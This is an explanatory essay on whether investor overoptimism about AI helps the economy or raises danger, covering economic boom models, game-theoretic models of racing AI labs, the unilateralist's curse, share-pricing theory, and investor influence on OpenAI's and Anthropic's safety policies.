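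Owners look rich while prices are high, but they pay for the boom through low actual returns, lower consumption, and losses when prices correct. In the successful boom, they have higher consumption and wealth later, but the June version shows that they still end up worse off overall if their initial optimism is extreme enough.

In the model, wages never fall below their starting level, whether the boom succeeds or fails. But the model has no unemployment, banks or workers with pension funds, so this result is not reassuring about a real economy.

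A successful boom also raises prices and lowers consumption more than is necessary to reach the high state, because the investors' error fades and so has to start well above the minimum. A smaller but steadier boost to expected returns would reach the same state with less effect on prices and consumption. Caballero notes that the boost need not come from a mistaken belief, so a temporary investment subsidy might also work if a government could judge its size and timing.

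### How easily the high state disappears

Overoptimism makes a lasting difference only if AI's productivity falls within a certain range. In the example, if each unit of AI capital did 4% more work, the low state would disappear and accurate prices would be enough to reach the high state. If it did 6% less, the high state would disappear and no amount of optimism could produce a lasting gain. The real range could be much wider, because Caballero chose the numbers to illustrate the model, not to match an actual economy. But AI is improving quickly, so it might soon be productive enough for the economy to reach the high state with accurate prices.

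The high state also depends on how long capital lasts. Caballero's May version treats obsolescence as extra wear, which raises the earnings required of capital. In the July example, the high state disappears if yearly wear rises from 5% to 5.2%, which shortens the average life of capital from 20 years to about 19.

AI makes up only about 11% of all capital in the high state. But if AI capital lasted six years, as AI chips do, and other capital still lasted 20, average wear would be about 6.3% a year, well above the limit. An economy that could use much more AI might still have a high state at that rate. Above about 7.4%, there would be no high state however much AI the economy could use, unless AI also became more productive.

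AI would probably become more productive as companies replace their chips, since they usually discard old ones because new ones do more work for the same money. With wear at 5.2%, making AI 4% more productive restores the high state. Obsolescence is therefore most damaging when chips wear out or lose value without better ones to replace them.

More expensive borrowing has a similar effect. In the May version, government deficits or worries about AI companies' debts can raise the cost of funding until the high state disappears. In the July example, an increase of 0.2 percentage points would be enough. Caballero cites research by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh finding that the debt for Meta's Hyperion data centre paid at least one percentage point more than comparable Meta debt. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the model's increase applies to all capital rather than to one project.

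### How much the model can support

Caballero calls the December version a "possibility argument", and this is still a fair description. He shows that a temporary mistake could have a lasting benefit, but doesn't estimate how likely that is or whether the AI boom is large enough. The dates in the example aren't realistic either. Even in the failed boom, where investors learn fast, the collapse cannot come before year 16.

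One part of the argument has a little evidence behind it. Caballero cites Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around major AI model releases, and interprets this as a sign that investors expect AI to lower interest rates eventually. But yields could also fall because investors expect slower growth or want safer assets, so the finding does not show that the economy has two stable states.

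The AI in the example is also modest, doing only as much work as 7% of the human workforce in the high state. The labs' most optimistic backers expect far more. A system that could do most human jobs might change wages and saving in ways that we cannot predict from this example.

Finally, the model includes no danger from AI. A successful boom installs AI sooner than accurate prices would, and the only costs Caballero counts from that speed are the consumption and investment losses of the people who pay for it.

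## Does more money make the race between AI labs more dangerous?

According to the hazard thesis, the main harm from overoptimism is the danger of building AI sooner. Overoptimistic investors could add to that danger by funding new labs, giving existing labs more resources, raising the prize that labs expect to win, or leading labs to underestimate the danger. The evidence comes mainly from mathematical models, since nobody has seen a race between AI labs finish. In most of the models, extra labs and a bigger prize add danger. The effect of more resources varies between models, and in some of them richer labs take more care.

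### More labs

Much of the later work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates the race between today's labs. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws its capability at random from between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

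A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams, and none of them knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction in safety divided by *µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI will now be more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is larger than *en*, teams take full precautions.

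The table gives the probability of disaster when *µ* is 1.5 and *e* is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 63% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 63% |

Adding a third team increases the danger in every row of the table. Information about the teams' capabilities also increases it, because a team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and teams that know they are evenly matched cut them to get ahead.

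Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, with one exception. If teams know only their own capability and *µ* is 6, so that cutting corners helps little, a third team lowers the danger from 3.7% to 3.1%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of three teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

This model includes the number of labs and, through enmity, the size of the prize. Teams cannot buy capability in the model, so money has no direct effect, but it could have an indirect one. If investors fund laggards until they nearly match the leader, capabilities differ less and *µ* falls. When two teams know nothing about capabilities, lowering *µ* from 1.5 to 1 doubles the danger from 25% to 50%.

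### Richer labs

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models labs racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each lab divides a limited budget between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total budget is split among more labs, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

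Giving every lab more resources also makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on how many labs there are. The effect reverses at a critical number of labs. That is also the number above which labs expect to lose from AGI rather than gain, though they race anyway.

A simpler race with invented numbers reproduces these results and shows why the sign changes. It has four rules:

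- Each lab has a yearly budget of 1. It spends a share *d* on speed and the rest on safety.
- A lab's chance of finishing in a given year is roughly *d* times its budget.
- If it finishes first, the chance that its AI causes a disaster is also *d*.
- A winner whose AI is safe gains 1. A disaster costs every lab 2. Labs discount the future at 10% a year.

No lab wants to change its plan when *d* = (1 − *U*)/6, where *U* is the value of the whole race to each lab. A lab that expects to gain from the race has something to lose by ending it quickly, so it spends less on speed.

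| Race | Value to each lab (*U*) | Chance of disaster (*d*) | Average time to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 0.09 | 15.1% | 3.3 years |
| Two labs, budgets doubled | 0.11 | 14.8% | 1.7 years |
| Three labs | −0.07 | 17.8% | 1.9 years |
| Three labs sharing the original two budgets | −0.06 | 17.7% | 2.8 years |
| Three labs, budgets doubled | −0.08 | 18.0% | 0.9 years |

Doubling the budgets of two competing labs lowers the danger, but funding a third lab raises it, even though that costs half as much. Almost all of the increase comes from having another competitor, since three labs that share the original two labs' combined budget are nearly as dangerous as three with full budgets.

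More money brings the end of the race closer, so labs discount its outcome less. With two labs, the outcome is good for them on average, so more money makes the race worth more to them and they take more care. With three labs, each has a smaller chance of winning but still suffers from any disaster, so the outcome is bad for them on average. More money then makes the race worth less to them, and each lab tries harder to win. In this race, more money increases the danger when the number of labs exceeds 2 plus the prize divided by the harm from a disaster, which comes to 2.5.

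The three labs would be better off if none of them raced, but none would gain by being the only one to leave. A lab that dropped out would have no chance of winning the prize and would still suffer if a rival caused a disaster. Its payoff would be about −0.23, compared with −0.07 if it stayed in. Dziuda gives the same explanation to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), saying that since a catastrophe would affect firms either way, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

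A race with fewer labs than the critical number can still be dangerous. If each lab put its loss from a disaster at only 0.25, because it gave little weight to other people's losses, the critical number would rise to six. Doubling the budgets of two labs would then reduce the danger, but only from 31% to 30%.

Beliefs matter more than budgets in this example. If two labs overrate the prize by half, the danger rises from 15.1% to 18.8%. If they instead think AI is half as dangerous as it is, the danger rises to 29.6%. In practice, investors give labs more money because they expect a large prize, so bigger budgets and inflated expectations tend to come together. If both labs' budgets doubled and they also overrated the prize by half, the danger would be 18.3%. The extra money would make them more careful, but not enough to offset their optimism about the prize.

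### When safety takes time

In that race, the danger depends only on how the labs divide their budgets between safety and speed. Doubling the budgets halves the time to AGI without adding danger, because the labs can buy safety as fast as they buy speed. But some safety research needs time as well as money, such as studying how each new model behaves before building the next.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this need for time. The model begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability better prepared but spends longer exposed to its risks. A catastrophe would destroy every lab's business, and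 finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule sets one level of capability research for all labs, chosen to maximize their combined value. In each of these cases, labs spend 5% of their computing power on safety. If every lab had to spend 25%, the chance of catastrophe under the common rule would fall to 4.1%. Racing labs would still run a 54% risk, partly because they would race faster in response.

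The gap is so wide because a lab has two reasons to ignore danger that the labs would take into account if they chose together. It counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and slowing down would give its rivals an advantage. Suppose everyone's chance of survival is 25%. A racing lab would accept another month of delay only if that raised the chance to about 27%, while labs choosing together would accept it for an increase to 25.06%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves fairly little. If a single lab slowed to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals would cut capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the danger would fall from 75% to 57%.

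These figures depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75% and the three labs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, then set the strength of the contest to the level that would make them do so. The model therefore calculates how strongly labs must want to win if they race this hard, and what would follow, but it cannot show that real labs do. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, so the gain shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If it starts below about 12%, the model no longer fits the assumed speed, because labs would go faster than that even if finishing early did not improve their odds of winning the prize.

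A larger prize would make the race much more dangerous. If the strength of the contest stayed the same, a prize a third as large would reduce capability research to 8% and the danger to 49%. A prize three times as large would raise research to its 95% limit and the danger to 81%. Labs respond to the prize they expect, so investors who persuade them to expect too much would have the same effect as a larger prize.

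Gan does not study richer labs, but the equations imply that if three labs each had twice the computing power, they would halve the share they use for capability and arrive no sooner, because they had already chosen the pace they wanted. Four labs already at the 95% limit would go faster if they could, so more computing power would speed them up and add danger. As in the race with budgets, money does more harm when there are many labs. The result for three labs depends on them judging the danger accurately and being willing to leave the extra computing power to their customers.

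### Deploying at an expected loss

A lab may even release a system that it expects to lose from. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rival "sovereign agents", each deciding when to deploy AGI. Deploying costs *I*, and the system is safe with probability *π*. If it is safe, it is worth *V*, and the slower rival gets a share *S* of that value. If it isn't, both sides lose *D*.

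leader's payoff = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower's payoff = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Both payoffs include the same expected harm from disaster, so it doesn't affect whether a side prefers to lead or follow. Leading is better once *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*], however bad a disaster would be.

Suppose deployment costs 10, AGI is safe with probability 80%, the slower side gets 10% of AGI's value, and a disaster costs each side 200. Each side prefers leading to following if AGI is worth more than 15.6, but expects to gain from deploying only if AGI is worth more than 69.4. If AGI is worth 40, the leader expects to lose 21 and the follower 37, so both sides rush to deploy, although each would rather that nobody did. Tan calls the range from 15.6 to 69.4 the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this range by raising the value at which deployment becomes profitable, while the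 value at which each side prefers to lead stays the same.

In Tan's model, optimistic investors can bring deployment forward by covering part of its cost. If they covered half and asked for too little in return, the value of AGI at which each side deploys would fall from 15.6 to 7.8. Tan assumes that AI becomes safer the longer its developers study it, so earlier deployment is also more dangerous. A larger share for the loser raises the threshold, which doubles to 31 when that share is 30%. A side that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an additional reason to deploy first.

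Each side leaves disaster out of its decision only because it expects that if it waits, its rival will deploy an equally unsafe system. If both sides waited, they would avoid the disaster. Tan describes the last stage of a race already under way, but also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the sides can still choose whether to race. In that model, they cooperate if they fear disaster more than they value being first.

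### When labs can watch one another

Labs are more likely to hold back if they can see and respond to each other's moves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms can either race at full speed or keep pace with safety research.

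The outcome depends on how the yearly risk of disaster compares with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

upper cutoff = (1 − *g*)*α*

Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed, *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get when they both race. If the risk is below this cutoff, they cannot keep to a safe pace, because either would do better by racing. Above the upper cutoff, a firm would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, so racing is no longer stable. Between the cutoffs, firms may race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

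Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by 10%, a rival's progress lowers them by 5%, and safety research advances at half of top speed. For simplicity, assume the risk doesn't depend on how far ahead the leader is.

| | Pacing impossible if yearly risk is below | Racing unstable if yearly risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.5% | 5% |
| Firms expect their own progress to raise profits by 15% | 5% | 7.5% |
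| Money doubles both firms' top speed but does not speed up safety research | 7.5% | 15% |

At a yearly risk of 4%, the firms in the starting case could settle on a safe pace. With either change in the table, they could not. If money also doubled the speed of safety research, the cutoffs would be 5% and 10%, still too high for pacing at a 4% risk. More money can therefore do harm even when there are only two firms, because they give up more with each year of restraint. The model does not cover changes in the number of labs, which Fudenberg and Koh fix at two.

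More danger makes Fudenberg and Koh's firms more cautious but does not affect when Tan's rivals deploy. The main difference is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see when a rival slows down and respond to it, and neither can end the race with a single decision. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain at intermediate levels of risk, because a firm whose newest models stay hidden for some time can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

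The earlier paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot resume development once they stop, and in which the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it. If each firm sees immediately when another stops, the firms never go further than a single imaginary firm that is "persistently overoptimistic about the profits from scaling". At every step, this imaginary firm wrongly believes its rival is about to stop, and it continues as long as the next step raises its profits by a larger percentage than the risk the step adds. Competition can push the firms in the model just as far, even though they don't share this mistaken belief.

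Real overoptimism would move that limit later. Suppose each month of development raises profits by 2%, while the monthly risk starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month. The limit is month 20, when the accumulated chance of disaster is 18%. If investors and labs believe each month raises profits by 3%, the limit moves to month 30 and the chance of disaster doubles to 36%.

In *Racing to Ruin*, when a firm has little confidence that its rival would ever stop, neither firm stops and disaster is certain. A lab whose backers seem willing to fund it indefinitely might look to its rivals like one that would never stop.

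All this seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information adds danger. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), partly reconciles the two views. Labs compete less when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that public information is more dangerous than private information holds only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. In less decisive races, public information is often safer. A lab that sells shares to the public must reveal more about its finances, but this would help rivals trust one another only if the lab also revealed what it was building.

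### If no lab wins everything

Critics of these models can object that AI development is not a race with one winner. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, disputes the view of scholars and economists who expect one company or a handful to dominate the market. Early leads have not lasted long. Little more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4, 16 labs had models that surpassed the original.

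The objection weakens the case for danger but does not remove it. In Gan's model, a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize only 55% of the time, so the contest is already far from winner-takes-all. If arriving early mattered half as much, three racing labs in the model would still face a 49% chance of catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms share the market throughout and have no finishing line, yet they may still race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that ordinary competition for customers is enough to create some pressure, because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

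A shared market also keeps more labs in business, and each may build dangerous systems. Emery and colleagues find that less decisive races are generally safer, but that danger rises the more the losers' precautions affect overall safety. Losers tend to be weaker labs that take fewer precautions, and every lab is tempted to rely on the others' caution.

Competition might instead push labs to outdo each other on safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* says such "races to the top" are possible, but that it is unclear whether they would outweigh the pressure to cut corners. If they did, funding another lab could make AI safer. Of the models above, only Armstrong and colleagues' allows for this, and only in a special case.

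In the earlier race with budgets, the danger with two labs falls from 15.1% to 9.8% if they share the prize, with 70% going to the winner and 30% to the loser. Adding a third lab still raises the danger, to 12.3% if the two losers get 15% each. Sharing also raises the critical number of labs from 2.5 to about 3.4, so doubling the budgets of three labs slightly reduces the danger instead of increasing it.

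The danger, however, depends on how the labs expect the market to turn out. The backers of the four rival labs discussed earlier each gave their own lab a 40% chance of taking the whole market. If investors value labs as if the winner will take everything, and the labs plan accordingly, two labs would run the full 15.1% danger for a prize they will end up sharing.

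## Do the least cautious developers attract the most money?

A lab that underrates danger can raise money even if investors are right on average. When some people overrate a project and others underrate it, their errors may cancel out in a survey, but only those who like the project will fund it or carry it out.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits sent to Australia and released them, expecting little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate how, when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the person most optimistic about it decides whether it happens.

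Suppose *N* labs could each release an AI system whose true value to the world is *V*. Each lab wants to release it only if *V* is positive, but its estimate of *V* contains a random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, then:

chance that at least one lab releases a harmful system = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose the release is worth −1, and each lab's error in estimating that value follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single lab releases the system if its error exceeds 1, which happens 16% of the time. With five labs making independent errors, at least one releases it 58% of the time, even though no lab is selfish and their estimates are right on average.

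The table adds a good system worth +1. The last column assumes that good and bad systems are equally common.

| Who decides | Bad system released | Good system released | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | 16% | 84% | 0.34 |
| Any one of five labs | 58% | Almost 100% | 0.21 |
| A majority of five labs | 3% | 97% | 0.47 |

Five labs acting independently almost never miss a good opportunity, and people who think overoptimism benefits society value overoptimists for the same reason. But the five labs make so many bad releases that the world would be better off with only one lab.

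The curse is weaker for projects that are obviously terrible. If the release were worth −3, the chance that at least one of five labs would make the mistake would be less than 1%. That is reassuring only if labs can judge danger fairly precisely. If their errors were also three times as large, the chance would be 58% again.

### Why prices follow the optimists

Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. Even if bidders judge an item's value correctly on average, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. *Limited Arbitrage, Segmentation, and Investor Heterogeneity* (2021) describes share pricing in Edward Miller's 1977 theory as an auction of this kind. A company has a limited number of shares, and they go to the investors who expect the most from it.

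Pessimists can push the price down by short selling, which means borrowing a share and selling it, hoping to buy it back later at a lower price. Miller argued that when short selling is difficult, pessimists can only avoid the stock, so the price reflects the optimists' views.

Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, illustrate this with a small model. Investors' estimates of a share's value are spread evenly around the true value, *µ*, from *µ* − *κ* to *µ* + *κ*. If everyone could sell short, the price would be *µ* − *R*, where *R* is the discount investors want for taking a risk. If nobody can, and *κ* is larger than *R*, then:

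price = *µ* + *κ* − 2√(*κR*)

Here are the results when the true value is 100 and the risk discount is 10.

| Range of estimates | Price with short selling | Price without short selling |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 110 | 90 | 90 |
| 60 to 140 | 90 | 100 |
| 10 to 190 | 90 | 130 |

The average estimate is exactly right in every row. In the last row, only the most optimistic third of investors own the share, and they pay 30 more than it is worth.

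Investors may even pay more than anyone thinks a share is worth. Scheinkman and Xiong (2002), in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, model two groups who see the same news but trust different parts of it too much. Suppose both groups now value a share at 100. Next year's news will lead one group, equally likely to be either, to value it at 120 and the other to value it at 80. Whoever owns the share then will either value it at 120 herself or be able to sell it to the other group for 120. Ignoring interest, she should therefore pay 120 for it today. Unlike the resale bubble described earlier, this one does not require the price to grow explosively.

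The evidence for Miller's theory is mixed. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* reports that shares were significantly overvalued when investors disagreed about them and short selling was difficult. But when Kaplan and colleagues made more hard-to-borrow shares available to short sellers in a 2013 experiment, prices did not fall, contrary to what Miller's theory predicts.

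The effect should be stronger for Anthropic because the company sold only about 8.4% of its shares in its public offering, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). In *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles*, Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong find in their model that bubbles are larger when few shares trade, and that prices drop when insiders become free to sell. In the last row of the table, doubling the number of shares would cut the price from 130 to 105 without short selling, but only from 90 to 80 with it. Between December 15 and February 2, Anthropic's existing shareholders become free to sell about 1.3 billion more shares, which is more than the whole offering.

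Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price on November 24, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. Technology shares were falling generally, so this is weak evidence for Miller's argument. When a lab's share price falls after an offering, buyers lose money, but the lab keeps what it raised and can still spend it on computing power.

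### Private companies

Optimists should have even more influence over private companies, because outsiders generally cannot borrow the shares to bet against them. A pessimist could short a listed supplier such as Nvidia instead, but would lose money if its shares rose for other reasons.

A private company also chooses which investors to approach, and it needs only some of them to agree. Suppose it asks 20 funds, whose estimates of its value are right on average but typically off by 30% in either direction. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 56% too high on average. If the fund that made it invests at that valuation, the company gets its money, and the public may never hear that the other 19 refused.

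Two things limit this effect. Experienced funds know about the winner's curse and can offer less than they think a company is worth. And a frontier lab may need tens of billions of dollars, more than its most optimistic backer can provide, so it has to set a price that less optimistic investors will accept.

### Losses that investors do not bear

Investors who overpay for a lab have overestimated its profit. But even investors who judge both profit and danger correctly can fund a dangerous lab, because the law normally limits a shareholder's loss to the money she put in.

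Suppose two labs each need an investment of 10. The careful lab will certainly pay back 12. The careless lab has a 90% chance of paying back 15 and a 10% chance of an accident in which its investors lose their whole investment and other people lose 100. The careless lab pays back 13.5 on average, so well-informed investors choose it. Society gains 2 from the careful lab but loses 6.5 on average from the careless one.

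Limited liability makes investors indifferent to how much an accident harms others, so they would make the same choice if it cost other people 100,000. They do care how likely an accident is, because they would lose their stake, and they would switch to the careful lab if the chance rose above 20%.

It also means underrating the danger makes an investor only slightly more willing to fund the careless lab. Someone who put the chance of an accident at 1% would expect it to pay back 14.85 instead of 13.5. If investors also had to pay for the harm, the same mistake would raise the expected payment from 3.5 to 13.85. Most investors would then avoid the careless lab, but any who still funded it would probably be those who most underrated the danger.

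### A bet that nobody could collect

Markets can price in the risk of an accident that bankrupts one lab, because short sellers would profit from it, but they cannot price in the risk of human extinction. An investor who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone within ten years could bet against AI shares, but she would not be alive to collect if she were right. If she were wrong, AI might well have thrived, and she would lose money.

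The risk of extinction does not make AI shares less attractive than other investments. Suppose an AI share and a government bond will each be worth 100 in ten years if humanity survives, and nothing otherwise. An investor should pay the same for either one, whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 20%.

Extinction risk could still affect interest rates, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save. If everyone believed the risk was 2% a year, lenders would want roughly two percentage points more interest. But a careful lab would face the same increase as a careless one. Rates can also rise because people expect rapid growth, so a rise wouldn't be reliable evidence of danger.

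### Who starts a lab?

If investors choose labs mainly by expected profit, they won't necessarily favour people who are wrong about the danger. Someone who thinks AI will become extremely powerful may expect both enormous profits and a serious risk of disaster.

The heads of the leading labs seem to be in this position. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Häggström therefore rejects ignorance as an explanation for their behaviour and suggests four others:

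- They think somebody else will build the technology if they do not.
- They believe humanity will be better off if their own company gets there first.
- They are confident that they can make AI safe in time.
- They respond to short-term commercial incentives.

The second and third of these could involve overconfidence even in someone who judges the general danger correctly. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group may have been right about its rival, but together they created four labs, and in most models of the race more labs mean more danger. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that Bostrom and colleagues assume a step is equally good or bad whoever takes it, while the founders believed it mattered a great deal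 who built the technology.

People who think the danger is too great mostly do not start labs, so investors choose from a group that already leans towards going ahead. Similarly, Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone who can take a step votes on it, the vote leaves out people who could have become able to take it but chose not to because they thought it was wrong.

### What favours careful labs

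Anthropic's fundraising is a counterexample to the idea that carelessness attracts the most money. Many people regard it as a leader on AI safety, and it raised $119.5 billion in November from its public offering and the private sale alongside it (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). A reputation for caution does not prevent a lab from raising enormous sums. But investors may have been attracted by its revenue, and a lab can be more careful than its rivals and still not be careful enough.

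Caution can also be profitable. Companies that rely on an AI system want it to behave predictably, researchers who worry about safety can move to another lab, and a serious accident could cost shareholders a lot of money. These pressures work best against visible failures, because a customer can tell whether a model makes frequent mistakes but not whether it has a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

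Even visible failures may not put a careless company out of business. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two examples. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and 346 people died in crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Both companies are still very large. Their survival shows that a large company can withstand a scandal, but not that cutting corners was profitable, since both faced huge settlements.

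*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to treating the unilateralist's curse as a flaw that affects everyone, however they reason. Someone who knows that the most optimistic person will decide can require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In an example by Bostrom and colleagues, each of four people should act only if they estimate the value at 1 or more. For an action worth −1, this would cut the chance of a mistake from 50% to 9%. A lab could follow the same rule, but it would risk falling behind any rival that did not.

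*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues from history that mavericks have done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved, but note that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies were too deferential, and that the curse partly corrected this. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), adds that humanity may have been lucky. If all those mavericks were in effect making one large bet on science, its success so far is weaker evidence than many separate successes would be.

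Finally, the labs' errors are correlated, because their researchers read the same papers, run similar tests and move between companies. If the correlation were 0.5, the chance that at least one of five labs made the bad release would fall from 58% to 41%. If they all made exactly the same error, it would fall to 16%, and extra labs would add no risk. But then the labs could not catch one another's mistakes, because whenever one underrated the danger, the other four would too.

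## Have investors changed how carefully AI companies behave?

Investors have changed how OpenAI is owned, and there is good evidence that they demanded the change. It is much harder to show that they have made any lab more or less careful with a dangerous model, because companies rarely attribute safety decisions to shareholders and most of these decisions have other possible causes, such as a rival's progress. Studies of airlines, factories and newly listed companies are better at separating investors' influence from other causes, but they measure more ordinary dangers.

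### OpenAI's restructuring

Until 2025 OpenAI limited what its investors could earn. The first backers could make up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Investors wanted ordinary shares instead. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who, according to press reports, could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a commitment of up to $40 billion. SoftBank disclosed that the total could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025.

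Investors' pressure on OpenAI to restructure is documented, and up to $20 billion was at stake. But their terms concerned ownership, and any effect on safety is alleged or inferred. In April 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control, twelve former employees argued in a court brief that the restructuring would encourage the company to cut corners on safety. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Investors eventually got their shares, and in return the attorneys general obtained a rule that directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide questions of safety and security.

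OpenAI's removal of the limit on its investors' profits may still affect how careful it is. In most of the race models, a larger prize makes labs less careful, and investors can now keep their full share of a very large prize. But nobody has shown that the change led OpenAI to handle any particular AI model differently.

Two weeks after it announced the SoftBank round, OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Under the revised policy, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after confirming that the risks have changed and publicly announcing the adjustment. The pressure OpenAI describes comes from competitors, and investors contribute to it only indirectly, by financing those competitors.

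### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if other labs did not. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors carried on.

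Anthropic kept the policy but gave up its promise to stop even if nobody else did, the part that would have cost its shareholders most. As late as September, the company was still citing the policy as a guide to when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

The race models give Kaplan's argument some support, but not enough. In Gan's example, a lab still cut the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points when it slowed down alone.

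Investor pressure is only an inference in this case. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, so it was not short of money. The argument for investor pressure has to be that investors expected rapid growth in return and that a promise to pause stood in the way. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to this argument. It alleges that fundraising and competition influence Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety rules do. This is plausible, but fear of rivals would explain the February decision equally well.

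### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies develop it irresponsibly, and that its own safeguards might prove inadequate (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Most of the document's warnings concern shareholders' money. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the prospectus has little about dangers to everyone else and proposes a second one for the public. But a prospectus exists to inform buyers of shares, so its emphasis is poor evidence of how the company behaves.

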